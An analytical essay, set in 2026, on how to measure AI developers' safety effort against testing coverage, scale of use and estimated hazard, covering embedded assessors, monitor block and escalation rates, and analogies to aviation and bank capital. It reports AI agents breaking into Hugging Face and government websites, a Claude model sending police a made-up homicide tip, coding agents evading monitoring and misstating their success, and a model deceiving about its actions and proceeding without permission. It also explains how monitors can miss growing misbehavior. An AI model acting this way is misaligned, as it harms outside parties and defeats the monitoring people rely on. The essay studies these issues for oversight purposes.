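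The saving shrinks if the transcripts get longer. If each one records days of an agent's work and takes four hours to read, reading the 545 flagged cases takes about 2,200 hours. The grader also has to be good enough, and a recent investigation gives discouraging evidence on this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and the outside investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents of their own. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators' report described these agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. That investigation was unusually tangled, though, and checking whether a chatbot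 refused a request is much easier to automate.

Small updates are the other reason testing might keep up. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the safety report for GPT-6 Astra instead of writing a new one. If an update only makes a model cheaper or more polite, its developer has little reason to repeat every test for bioweapons. A developer that releases ten small updates a year could reasonably do less testing per release than a developer that releases a single large update.

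But small changes accumulate. If a company repeats its full tests only when a model is at least 20 percent more capable than the previous release, and each update adds 10 percent, it will never repeat them. After five updates, the model will be 61 percent more capable than the last one fully tested. The company can avoid this by comparing each update with the last fully tested model instead, although a 20 percent threshold requires a meaningful scale of capability.

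### Outside assessors inside the company

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organizations.

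| Assessor | Subject | Time or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A second, broader assessment of monitoring is not yet final |
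| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |

This is a big increase in hours. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face breach over six days on site, or 18 working days in total if all three came every day. Apollo's six-person team alone will put in about 520 working days if everyone works full time, nearly 30 times as much.

Coverage increases much less. Apollo will spend those days on four claims listed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. All four matter, but OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they will add little to what is known about how much a released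 model could help a customer build a weapon. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four claims covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI controls much of what Transluce will see in the pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce writes that the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access. They can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public will learn least about the models that outsiders can't test. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will report publicly which requests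 OpenAI turned down.

Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover compute, equipment and a workspace. A count of OpenAI's safety spending would therefore include almost none of the assessors' work, even if they found something important.

Critics object most to the limits on assessors' access to employees and their messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". These limits affect coverage, because an outsider can spend months testing what the company has shown them without hearing about the problem that worries its engineers. OpenAI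 answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

The program is still better than the earlier practice, in which most outside testers saw a model briefly before launch. METR has said that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough to manage risk by itself, and assessors who can examine training data and monitoring records may catch problems that such tests cannot.

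### Estimating what the tests missed

Software engineers judge their testing by the fraction of known faults it caught before release. If testers find 60 faults and users later find 20 more, testing caught 75 percent. AI developers could publish the same figure for safety problems. Counts of the problems that testing missed are starting to become public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegations have yet to be proven in court, and calculating coverage would also require the number of similar problems that OpenAI's tests caught first.

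That fraction leaves out problems that nobody has found yet. Their number can be estimated the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by catching fish twice and counting how many were caught both times. Suppose one team of testers finds 20 problems in a model and a second team, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's problems. If it also found half of all the problems, the total is about 30. The two teams found 25 between them, so roughly five remain.

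$$\text{total} \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{n_{\text{both}}} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

If both teams use similar methods, they will tend to find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones, and the true number remaining will be higher than five. The estimate also requires two teams to examine the same thing without seeing each other's results. OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different subject, which covers more subjects but leaves little overlap for estimating what they all missed.

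## Safety effort divided by scale of use

Developers do most testing before they release a model. Other safety work, such as noticing that a customer is planning a cyberattack or that an agent has deleted the wrong files, starts only after release. Whether a developer needs more of this work as use of its models grows depends on the kind of work and on how the developer counts use.

### Users, tokens, agents and actions

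ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to about 1.2 billion in September 2026. A count of users is easy to understand, but it gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe once a week and someone who keeps twenty coding agents running all night. People also use ChatGPT more as they get used to it, sending about 50 percent more messages a day six months after joining, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*.

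Tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, are a closer measure of how much work the models do. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) gives the figures Sam Altman announced for 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI published newer ones in 2026. These figures cover OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | API tokens per minute |
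|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | 200 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 6 billion |
| 2026 | 900 million | 15 billion |

The number of users grew ninefold and the number of tokens 75-fold. If OpenAI had made its safety staff ten times larger over the same period, staff per user would have risen 11 percent and staff per token would have fallen 87 percent. Token use also depends on price. In summer 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, so a customer with a fixed budget could buy five times as many tokens.

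The number of agents running at once is a suitable measure of scale for companies whose software works unattended. The 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main internal platform, and any others its monitors covered, made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. If the 30,000 made all of these decisions, each averaged about one every 80 seconds.

Actions are the closest of the four to actual harm, because an agent does harm by acting. But renaming a file and sending a payment both count as one action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public API. If agents move from software engineering into banking or medicine, the average action could become more dangerous without the count changing.

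### Fixed costs and costs per user

When a developer trains a model to stop giving bad medical advice, the correction protects every user of that model, and the ten-millionth user costs no more to protect than the first. Monitoring, abuse investigation and incident response cost more as use grows. Let $F$ be the yearly cost of work that doesn't depend on use, $c$ the yearly cost per user of work that does, and $U$ the number of users. The effort needed per user is then

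$$\frac{E}{U} = \frac{F}{U} + c$$

Suppose $F$ is $100 million and $c$ is 10 cents. The company needs to spend $1.10 per user with 100 million users, but only about 18 cents with 1.2 billion. Safety spending per user falls 83 percent while every user remains as well protected as before, so it would be wrong to call the fall neglect. But spending less than 10 cents per user would not cover even the monitoring, so that is the minimum for adequate spending.

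Dividing only the second kind of spending by use is more informative. If spending on monitoring and investigation fell from 10 cents per user to 5, the company would either have found a cheaper way to do them or be checking less.

A large user base can also help the first kind of work by exposing rare faults sooner. If each user has one conversation a week, a fault that appears once in 10 million conversations will occur about 10 times a week among 100 million users and about 120 times among 1.2 billion. The larger company gets more reports and can fix the fault for everyone, although more people encounter it in the meantime.

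The work of investigating abuse depends less on how many people use a model than on how many are determined to misuse it. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) summarizes cases that Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026, including an operation linked to China that hit about 50 organizations and another case involving more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps. These cases show that a handful of accounts can take up far more of investigators' time than millions of ordinary ones, though they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is because Anthropic picked the most notable ones.

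Incident response can be expensive. After OpenAI's agents got into government websites without authorization, the company began reviewing old records to find out how far the problem went. According to *When AI agents slip the leash* in The Indian Express, the review reportedly cost more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI told over 100 organizations about possible unauthorized activity. At that rate, six months of the review would cost about as much as the UK AI Security Institute spends in a year. The cost depends on the number of records. A company whose agents take ten times as many actions has ten times as much to search, even if only one agent misbehaved.

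### What a constant rate asks of reviewers

Anthropic judges its oversight of agents by coverage, latency and escalation rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Coverage is the share of actions that are monitored, which was 100 percent on the internal platform. Latency is how long the check takes, usually a few seconds. The escalation rate is how often the monitors find something that needs further attention.

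The monitor that checks actions in advance blocked one decision in 47,000, which comes to at least 21,000 blocks in August, or nearly 700 a day. Mint reports that a second system, which reads records of agents' work afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reached people, or roughly one in 2,000 of those flagged.

If Anthropic uses ten times as many agents and they behave the same way, each of these numbers grows tenfold. The table below shows how many full-time human reviewers it would take to read the cases at each stage. It assumes 15 minutes for a blocked action or a flagged transcript, four hours for an escalated case, and a 40-hour week.

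| Cases people review | Cases a week now | Reviewers now | Reviewers with ten times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Blocked actions | 4,800 | 30 | 300 |
| Flagged transcripts | 100,000 | 625 | 6,250 |

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so it could not have people read every flagged transcript after a tenfold increase. It could hire 45 more reviewers for the escalated cases. It could also keep the same five reviewers and have software select more strictly, so that one flagged transcript in 20,000 reached a person. People would then not see nine out of ten cases that they would have reviewed before. If the software selects well, this may do little harm. But if Anthropic again reported "about 50 cases a week" after a year of rapid growth, the figure would look steady even though people were reviewing a tenth of the previous share of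 flagged transcripts.

Some of the monitoring work may grow faster than use. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current systems are likely to miss coordination between agents, which is visible only in the group as a whole. Thirty thousand agents form about 450 million possible pairs, and 300,000 agents form about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, so a monitor doesn't have to check them all, but it has to identify the ones that matter.

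The block rate can stay constant while agents behave worse, because it depends on both how often agents try something harmful and how often the monitor catches it. Suppose agents try something harmful once in 40,000 decisions, and the monitor catches 85 percent of those attempts and never blocks anything harmless. It will block one decision in 47,000. If agents misbehave twice as often and the monitor catches only 42.5 percent of attempts, it will still block one in 47,000, but nearly eight times as many harmful actions will get through.

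The second half of that example is a realistic worry. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch AI agents, as part of the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing. It found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Counts of blocked actions also omit actions the monitors missed, which a developer may take months to find. On July 18, 2026, during an internal test, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide, which the department flagged as spam. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions had not prohibited it from submitting forms, which fits another of Arora's points,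 that monitoring "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against".

Rates per action also look much smaller than rates per session. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent of them, and agents misrepresenting their success about as often. That sounds far worse than Anthropic's rate of one bad decision in 47,000, but if a session contains 1,000 decisions, Anthropic's rate also means that about 2 percent of sessions contain a bad decision. The match is a coincidence, because Zhang and Anthropic counted different behavior. Still, a company that wanted to look safe would have good reason to report its rate per action.

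### Passing the review to customers

Developers can also hand some of the reviewing to their customers. In November 2026 Anthropic began offering large customers a system that looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, since each step of an attack may look harmless alone. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage and that the customer's security team investigates the alerts. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

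If an outsider divided Anthropic's safety staff by its usage, the ratio would fall as more customers joined, but it would leave out the review hours that the customers' own teams were adding. Customer review should work well against a rogue agent or a dishonest employee, but it seems less useful when the customer's own management is behind the misuse.

Individual users do some of this work too. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an agent that handles tasks while its user is away, needs the user's approval before it makes a payment or deletes information. Anthropic acknowledges in Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) that "too many requests teach people to tap through them". In the study that The Decoder covered, new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so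 in over 40 percent. Whether experienced users have tired of the requests or learned when to trust the agent, the number of actions that nobody approves individually can grow faster than the number of sessions.

### Accident rates and accident numbers

Aviation faced the same problem. In 1997 a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore cited a Boeing projection that, unless the accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. Flying would have been no more dangerous for each passenger, but there would have been far more flights. The commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. The rate then fell faster than traffic grew, so the projected weekly crashes did not happen.

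If the accident rate falls more slowly than use grows, the number of accidents rises. Suppose an airline industry goes from 10 million flights a year with 20 fatal accidents to 40 million flights with 40. The rate halves, from two per million flights to one, but the number of accidents doubles. Someone deciding whether to board a plane should care about the rate, while accident investigators and rescue crews should care about the number because they have twice as much to do.

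People on the ground should also look at the total number of accidents. A person who lives under a flight path and never flies is no safer with a lower accident rate per flight if the number of flights overhead grows enough to offset it. Many people are in the same position with AI. The Philadelphia police, for example, weren't Anthropic's customers when they received the false tip. If agents send false tips at a constant rate per task and do ten times as many tasks, the police will get ten times as many false tips, and they have no reason to care how many other tasks the model did correctly.

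When the rate of harmful cases falls but their number rises, a developer can truthfully tell its customers that its product has become safer, while a regulator concludes that the public is worse off. The number of cases determines how many people the developer needs for work such as monitoring and incident response. The rate is better for judging whether the model has improved.

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

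Accident rates are informative in aviation partly because most accidents are separate events. A pilot's mistake in one plane doesn't cause the same mistake in other planes. But copies of one AI model share the same faults, so a situation that makes one copy misbehave may affect all of them.

Suppose a million agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing badly on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one agent will fail each day, and six or more will fail on the same day about once every five years. If instead all the agents share one fault, with a one-in-a-million chance each day that something triggers it, the average is still one failure a day, but the company would probably see none for decades and then a million at once. A record of no failures over billions of actions is much weaker evidence in the second case, because those actions amount to a small number of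 independent trials.

Aircraft can share faults too. Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the same flight-control software malfunctioned. Regulators grounded the whole fleet, and airlines put passengers on other planes. A business whose operations run on one company's AI agents might find it harder to switch them all off.

The second difference is that the worst AI harms might take only one use. Suppose one user in a billion wants to cause a catastrophe and could do it with a model's help. With 100 million users, the chance that at least one such person has access is about 10 percent. With 1.2 billion, it is about 70 percent. The risk per user is the same in both cases, but a catastrophe is more likely in the second. Adding a billion users who have no such intention would not increase the danger.

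The risk of biological misuse depends more on who can use a dangerous ability than on how many people use the model. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic considered its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it can't give the same assurance about today's models, and it has restricted access to a wide range of biological information that could be used for good or harm. If those restrictions work, fewer people may be able to misuse the ability even if the number of users doubles.

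The number of actions is also a poor guide to damage. In several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic reported, a person directed every step, so an operation with few autonomous actions could do as much harm as one with many.

### Internal and open-weight models

A model can be dangerous before it has any customers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research to three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A count of customers leaves out this internal use and most of what happens inside OpenAI, where agents produce 99.8 percent of the company's own weekly output tokens, according to TechRepublic.

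Internal use involves fewer people but may give a model more opportunities to do damage, since the model can work on the company's code and on the training of its successor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. An unreleased model has no customers, so safety effort per customer would be infinite however little effort the company made.

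For these models, the number of agents or actions is a better denominator than the number of users, but outsiders have to rely on the company for both counts. Anthropic plans to have the independent evaluators it hosts monitor figures like these, which would at least let someone else check them.

Nobody can count the use of open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on private machines, where the developer can't see or block what it does. A trained-in correction also loses its main advantage, because it doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded, and a user with some skill can train the protections away.

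Open models matter more the closer they are to closed ones in capability, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that they lag by only about four months. Anthropic took about that long to strengthen its safeguards against hacking before it released its Mythos models. If the same lag applies to hacking skill, people could download a model with similar abilities at around the time the guarded version went on sale. Downloads are the nearest substitute for a count of an open model's use, but a single download may serve one hobbyist or a cloud company with a million customers.

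## Safety effort divided by estimated hazard

Critics care about research budgets, capability and use because each is a rough sign of danger. Dividing safety effort by the danger itself would remove the need to infer it from these signs. If a model became ten times as likely to help someone build a weapon and safety work stayed the same, the ratio would fall by 90%, even if the model had few customers.

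Hazard is much harder to measure than dollars, chips or users, which can be counted. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so any estimate of their hazard is mostly judgment.

### Hazard before and after safeguards

Hazard before safeguards is the chance of serious harm per year if a developer used or released a model with no protections. Hazard after safeguards, or residual risk, is the chance that remains once the protections are working. If filters and monitoring cut the chance of serious harm by 90 percent, a 2 percent hazard becomes a residual risk of 0.2 percent.

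The measure should divide effort by the hazard before safeguards, because residual risk already reflects the effort. Suppose 100 safety staff would reduce a hazard of 2 percent to 1 percent, and 200 would reduce it to 0.5 percent. Doubling the staff would then double the ratio of staff to the original hazard, but quadruple the ratio of staff to residual risk.

| Safety staff | Hazard before safeguards | Residual risk | Staff per point of hazard before safeguards | Staff per point of residual risk |
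|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 200 | 2% | 0.5% | 100 | 400 |

The staff doubled, but the ratio in the last column quadrupled, because the extra people both increased the effort in the numerator and reduced the residual risk in the denominator. Anyone who knew that the residual risk was 0.5 percent would also have little need for the ratio, since they would already know how safe the system was.

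Many published estimates of AI catastrophe are residual risks, though seldom labeled that way. In the second part of his essay, Amodei argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and hold back their models, and he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A forecaster who expects a lot of good safety work will therefore give a lower chance of catastrophe, and dividing safety effort by that forecast counts the same work twice.

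The hazard before safeguards is hard to isolate because some protections are part of the model. Testers can switch off a filter, but they can't easily remove the effects of alignment training. Suppose a model would have a hazard of 4 percent without alignment training, 1 percent with it, and 0.1 percent with both alignment training and filters. The hazard before safeguards is 4 percent if alignment training counts as a safeguard and 1 percent if it counts as part of the product.

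Protections can also share weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection, including sandboxing, monitoring and alignment, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. If three layers each stop nine out of ten harmful actions and fail independently, one in 1,000 gets through. If anything that defeats the first layer also defeats the second, one in 100 gets through. A company that tested each layer separately would get the same results in both cases, and could underestimate its residual risk tenfold.

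### Hazard levels in company frameworks

Developers mostly sort models into levels of danger and attach required safeguards to each level, rather than stating a probability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must not be able to get that help from it easily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that company policies share, including plans to halt development if a dangerous capability arrives before its protections.

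OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says it will not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, the safeguards must also do this during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps the two kinds of hazard fairly separate. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers how well the protections work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and judges the residual risk.

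However, a level is not a number, so effort can't be divided by it. Levels also make effort rise in steps, while hazard may rise smoothly. Suppose four successive models have hazards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the company raises its effort from 10 to 40 when hazard reaches a threshold at 3. Effort per unit of hazard is then 10, 5, about 13 and 10. The ratio will fall between thresholds even if the company follows its framework perfectly.

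### What Astra and Claude Opus show

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and kept many Astra workloads paused until their environments met a higher standard. It also extended monitoring to all Astra inference involving tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

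On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and said it would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests.

Safety effort clearly rose when the estimated hazard rose, and it rose before OpenAI was sure the hazard had increased. We don't know whether it rose enough to keep the ratio of effort to hazard steady. For example, if the hazard from hacking tripled and the company doubled its security work, the ratio fell by a third. Monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the work it covered, so OpenAI increased effort mainly by covering more work.

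The limits on access probably reduced the hazard a great deal with little safety effort. If one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack, 10 million users would include about 100 such people, while 500 testers would have about a 0.5% chance of including even one. Turning away the other customers costs revenue but takes few staff and little compute, so it would add very little to a measure of effort.

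Anthropic's case concerns alignment risk, the danger that a model itself acts against people's intentions. The company judged this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These labels don't specify how much the hazard rose. If "very low" means one in 10,000 and "low" means one in 1,000, Anthropic would have needed ten times the effort to keep the ratio of effort to hazard constant. If they mean one in 1,000 and one in 500, it would have needed twice as much.

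The newer model may be more dangerous, or Anthropic may have learned that its models were more dangerous than it had thought. Between the two assessments, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. If that discovery raised the estimate, "very low" was probably too optimistic for Opus 5 as well.

Both judgments appear to describe the risk that remains with training and monitoring in place. If so, and if both were right when Anthropic made them, its protections did not keep pace with its models over those two months. That would be more direct evidence of safety falling behind than any figure for staff or spending, although the change is only one step on a verbal rating scale.

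### Disagreement, self-assessment and moving thresholds

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary widely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats 1 percent as the lowest estimate among experts. Gan's two scenarios assume 75 and 25 percent. The table divides McAleese's count of 1,100 safety workers by several such estimates.

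| Assumed chance of catastrophe | Safety workers per percentage point |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,000 |
| 1% | 1,100 |
| 10% | 110 |
| 75% | 15 |

The figures use different definitions and cover different periods, but the ratio would vary widely even if these matched. A trend based on one person's estimates is only slightly more reliable. If safety effort grows 40 percent in a year and a forecaster raises their hazard estimate from 5 to 10 percent after a bad incident, the ratio falls by 30 percent.

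People who follow AI closely can disagree about how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, he concludes that making the risk that small would probably require international coordination.

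Another weakness is that the hazard estimate usually comes from the company being judged. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of its own leaders, and its top executives can approve or reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Kasirzadeh (2024) focused on the first version of Anthropic's framework in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*. She argued that someone must hold developers accountable for misclassifying their own models, especially when they miss a danger.

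Suppose a lab spends $100 million on safety and estimates its hazard at 2 percent. It can double its ratio of spending to hazard by spending another $100 million or by finding reasons to lower the estimate to 1 percent, which takes analysts a few weeks. They can do this without lying. If the estimate is the product of five uncertain numbers, choosing a value 20 percent lower for each reduces the estimate by about two-thirds.

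Companies may also have a reason to exaggerate the hazard. A "Critical" rating signals to customers and investors that a model is powerful, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype. A company's estimates could therefore be too high or too low, and the bias could differ between its marketing and its release decisions.

Diligent testing can worsen a developer's ratio of safety effort to estimated hazard. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company dropped the planned release, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A developer that skipped those tests would have reported a lower hazard and therefore a better ratio.

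One remedy is to judge developers by the highest hazard that their tests can't rule out. Suppose one lab runs 30 tests and sees no failures, while another runs 1,000 and sees four. At 95 percent confidence, the first lab's results rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent, while the second lab's rule out rates above about 0.9 percent. This rule rightly favors the second lab, which tested more, even though its observed failure rate is 0.4 percent and the first lab's is 0. OpenAI did something similar when it tightened controls because it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

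Companies can also redraw the thresholds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross thresholds that largely date from 2023. The company presents this as a tightening, and some old thresholds probably do need revision. But loosening the thresholds could turn a failure into a pass. If a model's level requires 60 protective measures and the company has 40, it falls a third short. If a new definition moved the same model to a level that requires 30, the company would exceed the requirement without adding any measures. Scoring the same model under the old and new rules would reveal the change.

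OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, but it can still lower them in response to a rival's weaker safeguards.

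A single company can use two definitions of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal requirements, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller disasters are more likely than larger ones, so the estimated hazard is higher under the California definition, and the same safety effort gives a lower ratio of effort to hazard.

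### The lesson of bank capital

Bank regulators have divided protection by estimated risk for decades. A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors and lenders lost anything. Since 1988, international rules from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, have compared capital with risk-weighted assets. Under the original rules, a business loan counted in full, most home mortgages counted at half their value, and bonds from rich countries' governments counted as zero. Banks needed capital of at least 8 percent of the weighted total.

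The weights were crude, so the Basel II rules, published in 2004, let large banks calculate weights for many loans with their own models. For example, a bank might have $4 billion of capital, $40 billion in government bonds, $40 billion in mortgages and $20 billion in business loans. It then uses its own model to cut the weight on mortgages from 50 to 15 percent, and uses the room this creates to borrow and lend another $60 billion in mortgages.

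| | Total assets | Weighted assets | Capital over weighted assets | Capital over total assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | $100 billion | $40 billion | 10% | 4% |
| The bank's own weights | $100 billion | $26 billion | 15.4% | 4% |
| After $60 billion of new mortgages | $160 billion | $35 billion | 11.4% | 2.5% |

The bank ends up safer than it began on the weighted measure, even though its cushion against losses has shrunk by more than a third on the unweighted one.

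Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found evidence that real banks' models erred in the banks' favor. They compared German banks' risk estimates with what happened to the loans and found that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. Loans made under the model-based rules carried lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the lenders knew the loans were riskier than the models estimated.

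Differences between risk models can change the ratio even when no one acts in bad faith. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked large banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers, and found that differences in their risk weights could move a reported capital ratio of 10 percent by as much as two percentage points in either direction.

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3 percent of total unweighted exposure. The bank in the last row of the table would fail it. In 2017 they also agreed on a floor, so that a bank's own models can't bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives.

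Regulators kept the weighted ratio as well because the plain one requires the same capital for a government bond as for a risky business loan. A bank that cares only about the plain ratio therefore has a reason to hold risky assets that pay more. Passing both tests does not guarantee survival. Lehman Brothers reported a weighted ratio of about 11 percent days before it failed in September 2008. Its shareholders' equity was between 4 and 5 percent of its assets, which would probably have passed a 3 percent test too.

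For AI, this suggests publishing a plain ratio, such as safety's share of research compute, beside any ratio that depends on a hazard estimate. Suppose a developer's safety effort grows by half, its research compute triples, and it halves its estimate of the hazard. Effort per unit of hazard triples, while effort per unit of compute halves. That gap would give an auditor reason to check why the hazard estimate fell. A floor on the developer's estimate could also work. If an outside evaluator puts the hazard at 2 percent, a 72.5 percent floor like the banks' would stop the developer from claiming less than 1.45 percent.

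Hazard estimates are much harder to check for AI than for bank lending. Banks make thousands of loans, so researchers can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Suppose an AI developer claims a 0.1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe when the truth is 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 percent if the claim were right and 90 percent at the true rate, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the claim. Smaller harms, such as unauthorized access to computer systems, happen often enough that outsiders could test a developer's forecasts against actual incidents.

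### How much a society should spend

Jones's paper uses hazard differently, to work out how much society should spend on reducing it. He assumes a single risk of human extinction that arrives after ten years and is 1 percent if nobody spends anything to reduce it. He also assumes that half of that risk can never be removed, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the rest. He values a life at $10 million, the figure American agencies commonly use, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. His main case gives no weight to future generations.

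People should then spend on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point

$$\frac{\text{safety spending}}{\text{consumption}} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}$$

Here effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With a low effectiveness of 0.01, a 1 percent risk and a value of 180, the best level of spending is 1.8 percent of national income. Jones's full calculation gives a much higher level, 15.8 percent every year for ten years, because spending is more effective there than 0.01. Spending that much lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

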